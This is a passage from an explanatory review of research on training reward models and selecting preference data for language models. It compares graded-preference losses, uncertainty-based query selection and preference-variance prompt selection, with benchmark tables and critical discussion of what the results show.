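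They compared this method with three simpler ways of using grades. The first, from Meta's Llama 2, requires a larger difference in reward for a stronger preference. The second multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, and the third converts each grade to a fixed probability, such as 0.95 or 0.75. They also tried an "all-threshold" loss, which penalises the learner for every threshold the predicted gap falls on the wrong side of.

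Three language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were trained with each loss on each of the two datasets. Two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, measured how often the resulting reward models preferred the better reply. This gives 12 overall scores for each loss, and the table shows their averages.

| Loss | Average accuracy | Best score, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 71.1% | 7 |
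| Loss multiplied by strength | 69.4% | 2 |
| Larger difference for stronger preference | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Learned thresholds, not symmetric | 67.6% | 0 |
| Fixed probabilities | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric version is on average 2 to 4 points better than each of the three simpler methods. But it is only 0.2 points better than the best of the three in each case, so a developer who tried all three on the benchmark would lose very little by using the best one. The version without symmetry averages 3.5 points lower than the symmetric one, although it adds only three thresholds, which should hardly matter with thousands of training pairs. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from variation between training runs or from difficulties in fitting the thresholds.

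All six losses use the same grades, so the table shows how much a better loss helps with graded data, but not whether grades are better than plain comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues give some evidence on that question from a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the model made 433 errors with ordinary Bradley-Terry training and 282 with the symmetric threshold method. The 35% reduction combines the effects of the grades and the new loss. It is consistent with the proof and experiments of Liu, Pan and colleagues.

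The threshold model also made smaller errors, with the average difference in reward between the two replies in a misordered pair falling from 3.8 to 0.5. This comparison is hard to interpret because the penalty on thresholds also affects the scale of the rewards. If all of one model's rewards are smaller, its errors will be smaller too, even if it ranks replies no better.

A more direct test measured how well the models predicted the grades of 448 new pairs. The symmetric method predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of them and came within one grade for 72.5%. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the simpler methods, and the best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%. Random guessing among the seven grades would be exactly right 14% of the time. Training with the threshold loss therefore made the distances between rewards more meaningful, which matters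 when a developer needs to weigh a large improvement on one prompt against a small loss on another.

Precise grades seem to matter less for ranking replies. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one grade and retrained the model. Even when they shifted every label, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The learned thresholds could have corrected for the shifts if they were systematic; otherwise, the fine distinctions between neighbouring grades contributed little to this benchmark. Accuracy also held up when the researchers replaced a quarter of the labels at random, and the model still learned something useful when they replaced half.

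Learned thresholds remove the need to guess what each grade means, but they don't correct for differences between raters, because the model uses one set of thresholds for everyone. If some raters call a reply "much better" whenever it is better at all, their grades still count for too much.

### Asking about fewer, better-chosen examples

Choosing better questions is the other way to use a labelling budget well. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated trainers in three small games and a simulator of blood glucose in people with diabetes. After each attempt, the trainers labelled particular actions as right or wrong. The program selected the actions for which its estimate of the best action was most uncertain.

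The program also estimated how reliable each trainer was. If a trainer is right with probability C, each approval multiplies the action's weight by C/(1 − C), which is 4 for a trainer who is right 80% of the time. A trainer who is wrong 80% of the time is as useful once the program has estimated this, because an approval then divides the weight by 4.

Erskine and colleagues report that the program learned faster in most of the tasks when it asked about behaviour it was unsure of, though they call these results preliminary. The improvement was clearest where actions had predictable consequences. In other tasks, this form of uncertainty sampling may have wasted questions on uncertainty due to chance.

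Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, compared language models trained on selected prompts with models trained on random prompts, using the same number of labels for each. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. To score a prompt, they generated five replies and used an existing reward model to calculate the probability p that each reply would beat each of the others. The prompt's score, called its preference variance, is the average of (p − ½)² over all pairs. Two replies whose rewards differ by 4 contribute 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25, while two whose rewards differ by 0.2 contribute only 0.002.

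Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the training update from a prompt is at most a multiple of the cube root of this variance. The model can therefore learn little from prompts whose replies are all about equally good. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a high variance does not guarantee a useful update. The cube root also makes the limit loose, since a prompt with a thousandth of the variance could still produce an update a tenth as large.

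Two language models were trained on half the prompts from each of two datasets, either the half with the highest variance or a random half. The table gives the gain from selecting the high-variance half, in percentage points. Both benchmarks measure how often a judge prefers the trained model's replies to those of a reference model, and the first column adjusts for reply length.

| Model and dataset | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
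|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Llama, Chatbot Arena | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Selection beat random choice by an average of 1.6 points. It never did worse, but one of the 12 gains was zero and two others were 0.3 points or less. These figures don't show how many labels selection saves. Measuring that would require training on random subsets of several sizes until one performed as well as the selected half.

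The rule is almost the reverse of uncertainty sampling, since it favours prompts where the reward model is confident about which replies are better. This is consistent with the calculations on large gaps, where one comparison is nearly enough to establish the order for a learner that hasn't already learned it. Here the learner is the language model, which may not yet have learned a preference that the reward model predicts.

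The effects of better pairs and better labels are hard to separate in this experiment, because the same reward model chose the prompts and supplied the labels by picking the replies it scored highest and lowest. When two replies are nearly equal, a small error in the reward model can reverse the label, so avoiding such prompts also removes many wrong labels. The method also needs a good reward model to start with, and the label count excludes any labels used to train that model.

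Guo and colleagues tested how much the reward model's quality matters by selecting prompts with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On two further datasets, preference variance did 0.4 to 2.1 points better than choosing the prompts with the largest score difference between any two replies. The smallest reward model worked about as well as the largest. Variance uses all ten pairs among the five replies, so one inaccurately scored reply distorts it less than it distorts the largest difference.

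Their most striking result uses the labels that came with UltraFeedback, which they describe as human annotations. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval, compared with 36.4% for the full dataset and 24.2% before training. But they did not train a model on a random 10% for comparison. The model trained on the full dataset stopped improving about two-thirds of the way through training, so many of the labels may have been redundant, and a random 10% might have done nearly as well.
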